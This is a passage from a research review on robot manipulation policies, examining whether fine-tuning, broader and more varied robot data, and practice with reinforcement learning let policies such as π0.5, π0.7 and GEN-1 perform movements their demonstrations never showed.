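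Another way to test whether the skill survives is to correct where the policy goes without changing the policy itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, recombined LIBERO tasks by changing the target, the destination or the scene. π0.5 scored 94% on the original tasks and 39% on the recombined ones, where four other general policies scored between 9% and 21%. The team then added software that locates the named object, moves the gripper to a nearby pose taken from the demonstrations, and hands control back to the unchanged policy. Success rose by up to 57 points in simulation and 75 on a real arm. Some of the gain comes from the software itself, which also limits the policy's movements after the handover and sometimes finishes the placement. Even so, gains this large would be unlikely if the policies had lost the ability to grasp and place.

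### Recording the second scene

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give the policy the same instruction in a scene where it calls for a different movement. They made such scenes in LIBERO by mirroring the objects and the gripper's path, replaying the mirrored path in the simulator, and keeping the runs that succeeded. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, also trains the policy on each recording and its mirrored copy in the same update.

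They compared three versions of π0.5, all fine-tuned with the language model's parameters fixed. With the original demonstrations, the policy succeeded on 36% of tasks with swapped positions. Adding the mirrored runs raised this to 56%, and training in pairs raised it to 59%. The policy had not simply memorised the test layouts, because even in the closest mirrored layout, objects and fixtures were on average 6.4 centimetres from their test positions.

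The mirrored scene also has to look different from the original. In the Object group, reflecting the scene front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on *familiar* tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the policy now had two movements for one instruction and few visual cues for choosing between them. Reflecting the scene left to right avoided this drop.

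The retrained policy improved only on what the new recordings covered. Across the 381 trials, replays fell from 69% to 47%, and trials that met the changed request rose from 27% to 48%. In the Spatial group, when an instruction named a new destination, the official π0.5 carried out the old placement in 29 of 30 trials, and the retrained policy did so in 3. But every Spatial instruction in the training data named the same black bowl. When the team replaced the word "bowl" with another object's name, both policies still picked up the bowl.

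The team repeated the experiment on a real UR5e arm, with 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One policy learned from 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout, and the others learned from 25 per object in each of four layouts.

| Successes on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
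| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Positions found in no demonstration | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| New object at a new position | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Training in one layout doesn't teach a policy that objects can be in different places, so its 3 of 40 is hardly surprising. It is more useful to know that rearranging the table helped so much without any extra demonstrations. A single-layout policy trained on a quarter as many demonstrations did about as badly as the one trained on 400, so the extra demonstrations in the same layout had barely helped. Practice in simulation, with a reward for success on the original LIBERO tasks, also moved the standard policy's scores on swapped positions and changed tasks by no more than 4 points.

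### Learning to move before learning to listen

Xu and colleagues blame the order of training. Their method, also called APT, first trains the action expert on images and movements with no instructions at all, while the VLM stays frozen. The expert learns which movements are plausible in a given scene. The team then adds the instruction and trains the whole policy. In symbols, with v for the images,

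π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor covers what a robot might do in the scene, and the second covers how well each movement matches the instruction. The hope is that language is then needed only to select among movements the expert already knows.

On a simulated pick-and-place test with random layouts, the same network succeeded with unseen objects 84% of the time with this first stage and 56% without it. When the surroundings were also new, those rates fell to 58% and 34%. On a real arm, with 30 demonstrations per task, APT and π0.5 did about equally well with familiar objects, succeeding in 29 and 27 of 30 trials. When the objects, containers and surroundings were all new, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16.

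Xu and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO result is harder to interpret. They report average scores of 27% for APT and 11% for π0.5. Most of that gap comes from changed tasks, where they give π0.5 scores of 0% or 1%. Chen and colleagues' corrected scores for π0.5 on those tasks range from 11% to 53%, and their average for it over swapped positions and changed tasks is about 26%, roughly the same as APT's. The fault in the released code would produce near-zero scores like Xu and colleagues' if their π0.5 runs used that code. Their APT runs must have received the new instructions, since APT reached 62% on the changed Spatial tasks. The two teams' versions of π0.5 may also differ. These uncertainties don't affect the pick-and-place and real-arm comparisons.

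APT changes the network's starting point, and so which of the rules that fit the demonstrations the network is likely to learn. The ambiguity between the apple rules remains because the demonstrations are the same.

### Asking for the opposite

The strongest reply to these results comes from a policy with far broader training. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues test Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5 and π0.6 on two requests that reverse patterns in its training data. In the recordings of table clearing, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team asked the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The recordings also showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the reverse, so the team asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

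The older policies struggled with both requests. π0.7 made far more progress on them. It needed only the instruction to deal with the dishes and rubbish, but to move food from the microwave to the fridge it also needed goal images, which a separate image model generates to show how the scene should look a few seconds later.

Goal images probably help because an image model, trained on a great many web images, interprets the instruction for the scene instead of leaving that to the policy trained by imitation. If the apple is on the right, a goal image for "pick up the apple" would show the gripper on the right. π0.7 then has to find the movement that leads from the current view to that image, and every recording contains examples of this, whatever its instruction.

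Both reversed tasks are new combinations of largely familiar movements. Elsewhere in π0.7's data, operators put ketchup in a fridge and closed a microwave, and dropping a plate in a bin takes much the same movement as dropping it in a tub. The tests show that an instruction can override a habit, but not whether π0.7 can produce a movement absent from its data.

### Narrow data or small models?

Few of the failing policies were small. π0.5 has more than 3 billion parameters and had broad training before its makers fine-tuned it on LIBERO's 2,000 demonstrations. That narrow fine-tuning seems to matter more than the model's size. Varied recordings often show the same instruction in different scenes without anyone planning it, which may be why INT-ACT's policies, trained on recordings from several kitchens, mostly went to the right object. The Calvin benchmark contains the same instructions in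 rooms where the drawer and the switch are in different places. When Chen and colleagues paired those demonstrations during training, π0.5's success at completing five tasks in a row rose from 58% to 76% with no new data.

Broad training has not fully solved the problem, since π0.5 and π0.6 both struggled with the reversed tasks even though neither had been narrowly fine-tuned. π0.7 differs from them in its data, prompts, memory and goal images, so its success can't be credited to any one of these. Chen and colleagues tested only policies fine-tuned for particular tasks, and no tasks that depend on sustained contact, so their 69% is not an estimate for a large general policy.

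Many users of open policies fine-tune them on a small set of their own recordings, though. The UR5e trials are the closest match for these users, because the policies in those trials also started from the general π0.5 model.

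## Does more, and more varied, robot data widen what a policy can do?

The UR5e policies learned more from recordings with the table rearranged than from extra recordings of the same layout. Robotics companies now apply that lesson with more data than RT-2's developers had. In 2023 Brohan and colleagues attributed RT-2's missing skills to a dataset with too little variety of movement. By April 2026 one company had recorded more than 500,000 hours of people handling objects.

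Larger and more varied datasets clearly improve a policy's performance on familiar tasks and reduce the number of demonstrations it needs to learn an unfamiliar one. It is much less clear whether they enable a policy to make movements absent from the data, because most scaling studies don't measure that.

### What the recordings cost

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports that RT-1 and RT-2 learned from 130,000 demonstrations, which took 17 months to collect on 13 robots. That is about 28 demonstrations per robot per working day. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) lists RT-1's data and DROID, another large public dataset, among the teleoperated collections that often took months and several robots to record.

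The largest datasets are collected without a robot. A person does the task with a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's and carries a camera. Software works out the gripper's path from the video, and that path replaces an operator's commands. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) introduces a VLA policy pretrained on such recordings. The company Generalist collects data with low-cost devices that people hold or wear for its GEN models, described in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) and in its GEN-1 announcement (2026).

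| Dataset | Size | How people recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 and RT-2 | 130,000 demonstrations | Teleoperation |
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million runs on 22 types of robot | Pooled from many laboratories |
| Toyota's own data (2025) | 545 hours, 532 tasks | 468 hours on real robots, 45 in simulation, 32 with handheld grippers |
| π0 (October 2024) | About 10,000 hours, plus public datasets | Teleoperation |
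| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (2026) | Over 100,000 hours | Handheld grippers |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 hours, growing by over 10,000 a week | Handheld or wearable devices |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 hours | Handheld or wearable devices |

Ding Yan, joint chief technology officer of the robotics company 鹿明机器人, gave an outside estimate that collecting 270,000 hours would take at least 1,000 people most of a year or even a full one. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported this in *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). Each person would contribute 270 recorded hours, or about ten a week over half a year and five a week over a full year. At 40 hours a week, they would be paid for between 1 and 2 million hours in total, or roughly four to eight for every hour of recording. The rest presumably goes on travelling, resetting scenes and unusable recordings. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour,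 the labour would cost between $15 million and $30 million. Teleoperation would also require buying a robot for each person collecting at any one time.

### More places or more demonstrations?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer to the question of which robot data is worth paying for. They used handheld grippers to record two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its pad. They varied the object in one set of recordings, the place in another and both in a third, with 32 variations in each set. They then trained policies on subsets of the recordings and tested them only on objects or places that were not in the training data. Testers scored each step of a task, and a perfect run scored 1 in total.

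The score on unfamiliar objects passed 0.8 with 8 objects in the training data and 0.9 with 32. More demonstrations with the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. With each place paired with its own object, the gains levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. Zhang, Qi and Zheng also report that extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns on long tasks with soft objects.

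Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law. If Y is the shortfall and X is the number of training objects, places or pairs, then

Y = β · X^α

where β and α are constants fitted to the results and α is negative. For the mouse task, they predicted that a score of 0.99 with new objects in new places would take 1,191 pairs. Their policy scored about 0.93 with 32 pairs, so cutting the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.01 would take 37 times as many. Put another way, halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many places.

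Following the recipe, four people needed only one afternoon to record demonstrations for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials, respectively, across eight unfamiliar places.

Each of these policies learned a single task, and the extra variety mostly improved its vision. Enlarging the image encoder raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90. Enlarging the part of the network that produces the movements did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 from the smallest version to the largest. One explanation Lin and colleagues offer is that even the smallest version could represent all the movements in the data. Recordings from thirty-two kitchens include many different bottles and tables, but the pouring movements are much the same. The team did not test new tasks because they thought doing so would require recordings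 of thousands of tasks.

This kind of variety doesn't necessarily improve precision either. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) groups work like this under scaling for "breadth", which it calls "largely orthogonal" to scaling for precision.

### More tasks and more hours

The Toyota team varied the number of tasks instead. Their policies, called large behavior models, generate action chunks from noise much as π0 does, but start from the pretrained image and text encoders of CLIP, not from a VLM. Pretraining used the 545 hours in the table and about 1,150 hours from Open X-Embodiment. The team pretrained one version on a quarter of their own tasks, one on half, one on all of them, and one on all of them plus the Open X-Embodiment data. They then fine-tuned each version on five long simulated tasks set in a kitchen scene absent from the pretraining data, and ran 200 trials per task.

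When the Toyota team fine-tuned policies on only 15% of the available demonstrations, task progress rose steadily with the number of pretraining tasks, and the differences between all the versions were statistically significant. The team thought that a policy with less pretraining might do just as well if it had plenty of demonstrations of the task itself.

They also scored the policies before any fine-tuning, and the version with the outside data again differed significantly from the version without it. But the task progress score gives credit for milestones such as grasping the right object, so a policy can earn points with movements it already has. The team did not expect the untuned policy to succeed at all on the tasks they considered complex.

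Generalist measures scaling mainly by prediction error, the squared difference between the movement its model predicts and the one a person recorded. The company fits the error on a new task after fine-tuning with

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants for that task. If α were 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. The gains also depend on the size of the network. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

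A policy's prediction error can fall without the robot performing better. Lin and colleagues often found that the two did not match, so they relied on scored trials. Generalist calls one of its tests zero-shot because the training data omitted the task, but this test is also scored on recordings, so it does not show whether a robot could do the task.

In Generalist's blind trials on real robots, more pretraining also raised the success rate. The policies were fine-tuned on the target tasks, some with 5.6 hours of data. The best had more than 550 hours and reached 99% success in certain cases.

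The company also concluded that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. It pretrained models on eight datasets from several suppliers and fine-tuned them on the same tasks. Two datasets from one supplier were labelled "Objs" and "Skills", presumably because one varied the objects and the other the skills. In all three groups of tasks, the model pretrained on the skills dataset had a prediction error 3% to 4% lower than the model pretrained on the objects dataset. This comparison is the most relevant to Brohan and colleagues' explanation of RT-2's limits, and it weakly supports that explanation. On another measure, which penalises a model for proposing movements far from the recorded one, the model pretrained on the objects dataset did better in two of the three groups.

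### Removing the most varied fifth

Ai and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on undemonstrated behaviour. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. They then tested both versions and the full model, without fine-tuning, on some short tasks for which they had not deliberately collected recordings.

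The full model and the one trained without a random fifth of the training data both did significantly better on every task than the one trained without the varied fifth. Both reduced models lost the same amount of data, so volume cannot explain the difference between them, and task variety evidently helps with more than the recorded tasks.

This result has two possible explanations. Varied recordings may teach a network something general about turning an instruction into a movement, such as how objects respond to pushing or how a tool extends the gripper. Or the missing fifth may simply have contained the movements that the test tasks needed. If a robot has to scoop rice and the only recordings of scooping were in that fifth, removing them would hurt the policy even if it had learned nothing general from the rest.

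Deleting data by movement would help to separate these explanations. The team could remove every run that contains scooping, whatever its label, keep the rest of the varied data, and test whether the robot can still scoop. Finding those runs would be laborious. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets are hard to divide cleanly, and that skills related to their unseen tasks may appear in the data under other labels or as part of other tasks.

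Their work also shows that more data can make a policy worse. They sorted recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Without labels for speed and quality, adding the poorer recordings could lower performance. With the labels in the prompt, performance kept improving as recordings were added, because the model could learn from the slower runs and still be prompted for fast, high-quality folding.

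### The usual remedy is to record the missing task

In practice, most developers who want a general policy to perform a new behaviour record demonstrations of it and fine-tune. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a commercial service for this in *Frontier Models for Every Robot*. Customers upload demonstrations, fine-tune one of the company's models, test it on their robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this cycle, one customer, Almond, had a policy for its own robot arms that removes rough edges from metal parts.

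Physical Intelligence had tested the approach on harder tasks in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Benjie Holson had proposed the tasks as a challenge for the field. They included washing a greasy pan, using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out, which require the sustained contact and tool use that RT-2 had failed at. The team fine-tuned π0.6 on under nine hours of data for most tasks, and on about eight for the sock. By Ding's estimated ratio, eight recorded hours would take 32 to 64 paid hours, or about a week of one person's work, but that ratio comes from handheld recording and may not hold for teleoperation.

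The policies succeeded in 52% of attempts and made 72% task progress on average. When the team instead fine-tuned an ordinary VLM with no earlier robot training, it never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. π0.6 had therefore learned something from recordings of other tasks that helped it with very different ones. It is reasonable to call this general motor ability, but it only showed once people had demonstrated the new task.

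More recordings would not have helped with at least one task on the list, turning a dress shirt the right way out, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

The Toyota team measured the size of the benefit more carefully. They ran 50 real-robot trials per task for each policy, with evaluators who did not know which policy they were watching. The five new real-world tasks included setting a breakfast table, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, and coring and slicing an apple. Fine-tuned policies had a significantly higher success rate than policies trained from scratch on two of the five tasks, and made significantly more progress on four. The policy trained from scratch never set the breakfast table successfully, and a pretrained one did better even with 15% of the demonstrations. Pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five.

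Toyota's real-robot data averages about 127 demonstrations per task. The team attributed low success rates on two simulated tasks partly to having only 49 demonstrations for each. Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at a task. When turning a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of trials and did worse than before fine-tuning. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position.

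Generalist reports the largest gains. These are the success rates for policies adapted to three factory-style tasks, with only about an hour of robot data per task in GEN-1's case:

| Success rate (%) | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

GEN-1's pretraining included no robot recordings, so the model had to learn both the robot and the task from that hour of data. The rise from 64% to 99% doesn't show the effect of extra data alone, because Generalist also changed the pretraining method, added practice with rewards and improved the software that runs the model. The company says some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

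### Would still more data produce a new movement?

The best argument that more, and more varied, robot data would widen what a policy can do is that policies need less and less new data to learn each task. Physical Intelligence wrote in its Robot Olympics post that a robot model need not learn every possible behaviour, only a "sufficiently rich and diverse basis" of them. The amount of new data needed per task has fallen from hours to an hour, and in August 2026 to minutes or a single short demonstration, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. If the trend continues, policies should eventually be able to do new tasks without any demonstration.

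Going from one demonstration to none differs in kind from going from a hundred to ten. A capable model can fill in what the missing repeats would have shown, but without any demonstration the policy has no example of the movement and must get it from the instruction. The studies of fine-tuning do not test whether it can.

In the earlier shelf example, a cup at position 5 lay outside the recorded positions, 0 to 3. With added recordings at 8 and 10, position 5 lies between examples, where networks usually do well. This argument suits reaching because positions on a shelf form a continuous range. It is harder to say which examples wiping would lie between. Recordings of dragging objects along a counter might teach the sliding, and recordings of pressing a sponge into a bowl might teach the pressure. A policy trained on neither has no similar examples to draw on, however large its dataset.

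Scaling curves average over many tasks, so they don't settle whether more data widens what a policy can do. Dyna Robotics pretrained a model on growing amounts of human video, and its average score over 14 tasks rose at every step. But its success at turning a lockbox key stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then reached 90% at a million, as topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. That jump could not be foreseen from the average. It could mean that a general ability had emerged, or that the larger collection finally included enough people turning keys.

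The same doubt applies to the improvised behaviour that Generalist describes. When GEN-1 was sorting car parts and something knocked a washer out of its grip, the robot sometimes put the washer down to grasp it again and sometimes used its other hand. The company says such behaviours are well outside the training distribution. They may be outside the hour of robot data for that task, but people often regrip small objects, and half a million hours of their work must contain many examples.

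Which explanation is right matters for predicting what the robot will fail at, though a customer may not care, since the washer ends up in its slot either way. If the policy mostly reuses movements from its recordings, its gaps will be the things people seldom did while wearing the device, and someone will have to find and fill them.

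## Can practice and failed attempts add behaviours nobody demonstrated?

Instead of paying people to fill every gap in its recordings, a company can let the robot attempt the task and learn from what happens. These attempts include the robot's typical mistakes and the situations that follow them, which clean demonstrations lack. But a policy that only copied its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so it needs an extra signal, such as corrections from an operator, labels marking each run as good or bad, or a score that it tries to raise.

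All of these methods have made robots faster or more reliable at tasks that people had demonstrated. There is little evidence that they add new behaviours, and the best of it concerns a way of plugging in a network cable.

### Correcting the robot's own attempts

Cloning leaves a policy without examples of how to recover from its own errors. Ross and colleagues, who analysed how those errors build up, also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

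1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy the recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

If the policy lets the cloth slide towards the edge of the table in step 2, the expert answers in step 3 that it should be pulled back, and the next policy is trained on that example. The first few policies may make mistakes that lead to situations later ones would never meet, so the expert can also choose some of the actions during the early rounds.

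With enough rounds, and under some technical conditions, at least one of the policies achieves the slower growth in errors described earlier, about uTε instead of T²ε. But the number of rounds in the proof grows roughly in proportion to uT, where T is the number of steps and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error. A 20-second task already has 1,000 steps.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, with a person as the expert in one and a planning program in the other. A robot arm is harder to correct this way, because a person can't specify the right movement 50 times a second without holding the controls. Robotics teams therefore use a looser version in which an operator watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong and hands control back. The policy gets corrections only for the moments when the operator stepped in.

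Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used such takeovers at Physical Intelligence and described their limits. Taking over disrupts the run, even expert operators vary in how well they do it, and takeovers can't fix subtle faults such as general slowness.

A takeover can add a new behaviour, but only because it is a demonstration. If a robot has never wiped a table and the operator takes the controls and wipes it, the movement comes from the operator. Unlike in ordinary recording, the operator spends time only on the parts the robot gets wrong.

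### Keeping the bad runs and labelling them

Developers usually discard failed and clumsy runs so that the policy won't copy them. Ai and colleagues kept them when they trained π0.7, along with attempts by their earlier policies, and told the network which runs were which. They added three labels to the instruction:

- speed, measured as the length of the run in time steps and rounded to the nearest 500
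- quality, a score from 1 to 5 given by a person
- mistake, a true-or-false mark that people put on the stretches where the robot did something wrong, such as missing a grasp

A prompt for peeling vegetables might include "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false". This specifies a good run lasting 8000 steps, which is 2 minutes 40 seconds at 50 steps a second. When the robot is working, the software always sets quality to 5 and mistake to false. It sets the speed so that only about 15% of the recorded runs of the task were faster.

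The labels matter because an unlabelled policy learns the whole mixture of behaviour in its data. If q stands for the quality of a run, o for what the robot observes and a for its action, then

p(a | o) = Σ_q p(q | o) · p(a | o, q)

Suppose 30 of 100 recordings show a quick, neat fold and 70 show fumbling. A policy that copies them all without quality labels will fumble about 70% of the time. Training on only the 30 good runs avoids this but discards the other 70. With labels, the policy learns p(a | o, q), the distribution of actions a given the observation o and the quality label q, and a prompt can then select good quality.

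This would explain why, in Ai and colleagues' laundry-folding experiment, poorer recordings could harm a policy trained without labels but kept helping one trained with them. Even from a slow run, a policy can learn how to find a sleeve or free a bunched-up hem.

The team also trained one version of π0.7 without labels and another without any of the robots' own attempts. Both did worse than the full model at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and the gap was widest in throughput, the number of successful runs per hour. The full model roughly matched specialist versions of π∗0.6, each of which had practised one of these tasks, and it had higher throughput than they did on boxes and button-up shirts. But π0.7's training data included recordings of the specialists' practice. The result shows that one general model can absorb what several specialists learned, though the specialists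 still had to practise.

Labels select among the ways of doing a task that are already in the data. A failed attempt at wiping, labelled as a mistake, shows the policy only one of many ways not to wipe. A technique called guidance can go a little further by comparing the policy's output with and without the labels and exaggerating the difference. If the output is 5 with the labels and 4 without, a guidance strength of 1.7 gives 5 + 1.7 × (5 − 4) = 6.7, which is beyond both. Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance can push movements to the limits of what the policy has learned and make them too aggressive, so it is a poor way to look for new movements.

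### How π∗0.6 judges its own movements

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on a score for what it does, so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. π∗0.6 is a version of π0.6 that Amin and colleagues adapted for this. Their method, Recap, turns the result of a whole attempt into a judgement on each movement:

1. After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The attempt loses one point for every time step and a large fixed number of points if it fails.
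2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the points still to come from the current images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, the prediction is minus the number of steps left.
3. The software compares each movement with that prediction. The difference is called the advantage.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold, the software adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative".
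5. The team retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, and then runs it with the positive text in its prompt.

The advantage is calculated over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = (points over the next 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that 2,000 steps remain, so V(now) is −2,000. One second (50 steps) later, it predicts that 1,900 remain. The advantage is −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = +50, because the predicted remaining time fell by 100 steps in only 50. If the later prediction were still 2,000, the advantage would be −50.

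This also helps when a mistake's effects show up late. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at a bad angle, it struggles to insert it later. A good value function drops at the bad grasp, because similar attempts tended to go badly.

During practice, the team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the movements counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they raised it so that only about 10% counted. Operator corrections always counted as positive.

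All of this came after ordinary imitation. The team first trained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the target task, and only then let it practise. They report the practice data for three tasks:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 300, with no corrections | Throughput up by 50%, success rate above 90% |
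| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 alone and 360 with operator takeovers | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600, with no corrections | 97% success |

Practice helped most on the harder tasks, making a double espresso and folding a button-up shirt, where throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half compared with the same policy before practice. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except folding the shirt. Each task had a time limit, and most failures at the separate stages of box assembly came from running out of time, so some of the gain in reliability came from working faster.

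The labelling method seems to matter. On T-shirts and shorts, the team also trained policies on the same practice data using two established methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor movements little or no weight in training, produced a reasonably reliable but much slower policy. A form of the PPO algorithm was stable but did not perform well.

The collar test comes closest to showing a change in behaviour. The team laid the shirt out in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down. Practice almost eliminated this fault without any new demonstrations. But the policy evidently folded the shirt correctly some of the time before it practised, so scoring its attempts could reinforce a fold it already made.

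### Practising only the hardest few seconds

Retraining a network with billions of parameters after every batch of attempts is slow. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed APT, trained only a very small network during practice. They began with π0.6, fine-tuned on one to ten hours of demonstrations of the task, and added a network that compresses the policy's internal results into one short list of numbers, the RL token. A second added network must reconstruct the full results from the token, so the token has to keep the important information.

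The team then froze all of this and trained two small networks on the robot. One, the critic, estimates how well an attempt will turn out if the robot makes a certain chunk of movements. The other, the actor, chooses the chunk, which lasts a fifth of a second and contains 140 numbers. The actor also receives the chunk that the frozen policy would have made, and its training loss is

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

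Here x is the token plus the robot's own position, a is the actor's chunk, ã is the frozen policy's chunk, and Q is the critic's estimate. β sets how strongly training pulls the actor back towards the frozen policy.

Suppose the frozen policy would push a plug 2 millimetres forward, while the critic's estimate peaks at 6 millimetres and falls with the square of the distance from there. If β weights the squared distance from the frozen policy's action, the loss is smallest at (6 + 2β)/(1 + β). The actor pushes 6 millimetres when β is 0, 4 when β is 1, and 3 when β is 3. The critic may be wrong because it has learned from only a few hundred attempts, and the pull towards 2 millimetres limits the damage.

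An operator hands control to the actor for the hardest part of the task, usually 5 to 20 seconds, marks the result and can take over. Xu and colleagues tried this on four tasks: driving a tiny screw, threading a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in a network cable. Each took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. Success on the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The robot could already insert the two plugs fairly reliably, and it became about three times as fast at doing so.

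Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the typical length of the cable insertion, which works out as follows at 50 steps a second:

| Who inserted the cable | Median steps | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.6 after fine-tuning | 228 | 4.6 seconds |
| Operators driving the robot | 146 | 2.9 seconds |
| The policy after practice | 66 | 1.3 seconds |

Half of the practised policy's attempts were faster than the operators' fastest demonstration. Cloning trains a policy to match the operators' pace, so there is no reason to expect it to produce this speed. Xu and colleagues also retrained π0.6 on the operators' corrections, in the style of DAgger. The retrained policy became about as reliable as the practised one but gained much less speed.

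### A wiggle that no operator demonstrated

The same cable task is the best documented case of a robot learning a strategy that was missing from its demonstrations. Before practice, the robot often touched the port, backed off, adjusted and tried again, sometimes several times. After practice, it usually pushed the plug in with one smooth motion. When that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug slightly until it went in. Xu and colleagues report that this behaviour "is not seen in the demonstration data" and came purely from exploration.

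By the strict definition, pressing and wiggling the plug is a new movement, because it involves a kind of contact that the task's demonstrations didn't show. It is a modest one, since the gripper was already holding the plug against the port. It could also have come from something other than exploration. π0.6 had trained on a very large body of earlier recordings, in which someone may well have wiggled an object. Operators also took over at times during the cable training, and the actor learned from data that included these takeovers, which the DAgger comparison also used. The paper does not report whether any operator wiggled the plug. Neither possibility rules out a real discovery, since trial and error should find this kind of trick.

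The other gains are improvements to tasks the robot could already do. The espresso robot made the same drinks faster and spoiled fewer. Physical Intelligence similarly writes in its π∗0.6 announcement that demonstrations "will serve to define new behaviors" and practice will perfect them. Practice on familiar tasks also doesn't seem to help much beyond those tasks, since it barely changed π0.5's scores on rearranged and changed tasks in Chen and colleagues' simulated test.

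### Why practice needs something to start from

Neither of Physical Intelligence's methods has been tested on a task that the robot could not do at all. Both started from demonstrations of the task, and there are good reasons to expect them to struggle without those.

The simplest obstacle is that somebody has to define the reward for each new task. A person can usually tell whether a table is clean, but a score based on success and speed doesn't reflect scratches on the table unless the person counts them as failure. In the collar test, the policy learned to fold with the collar up only when the other fold counted as a failure. People also have to put the shirt or cable back after each attempt. The cable training took two hours in total to produce 15 minutes of robot data.

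A harder obstacle is that a robot can't learn from a reward for success until it succeeds. The screw policy started with a 20% success rate, so it would succeed about 200 times in 1,000 attempts even if it never improved. But if a robot with no experience of wiping would clean the table by accident once in 10,000 attempts, it would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding even once in 1,000 attempts.

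π∗0.6's labels would not solve this by themselves. The threshold is relative, so about 40% of the movements would count as positive even if every attempt failed. If the value function saw no difference between one failure and another, those labels would be close to random. It might see a difference, because it first trained on demonstrations of many tasks and could perhaps recognise that a cloth on the spill is closer to success than a cloth on the floor. Amin and colleagues did not test it on a task without demonstrations. They describe their exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly does what it already thinks best and finds new solutions through random variation or an operator's help.

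Letting the robot vary its movements more widely is not an easy fix. When Xu and colleagues removed the pull towards the frozen policy, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of their method, even though the frozen policy was already good at the cable task. The robot has to search for 140 numbers every fifth of a second, which is impractical without a good starting point. The pull makes practice feasible, but it also keeps the robot close to what it learned by imitation.

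Practice could therefore make a policy reliable at a task nobody set out to teach it, if the policy already succeeded now and then. π0.7 succeeds at some tasks for which nobody deliberately collected recordings, and Ai and colleagues suggest letting it practise such tasks as future work. The list of releases on Physical Intelligence's website, which runs to October 2026, includes no such experiment. Practice of this kind would still not add tasks at which the policy never succeeds, which are the ones that most need a new movement.

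## Can human or predicted video supply the missing movements?

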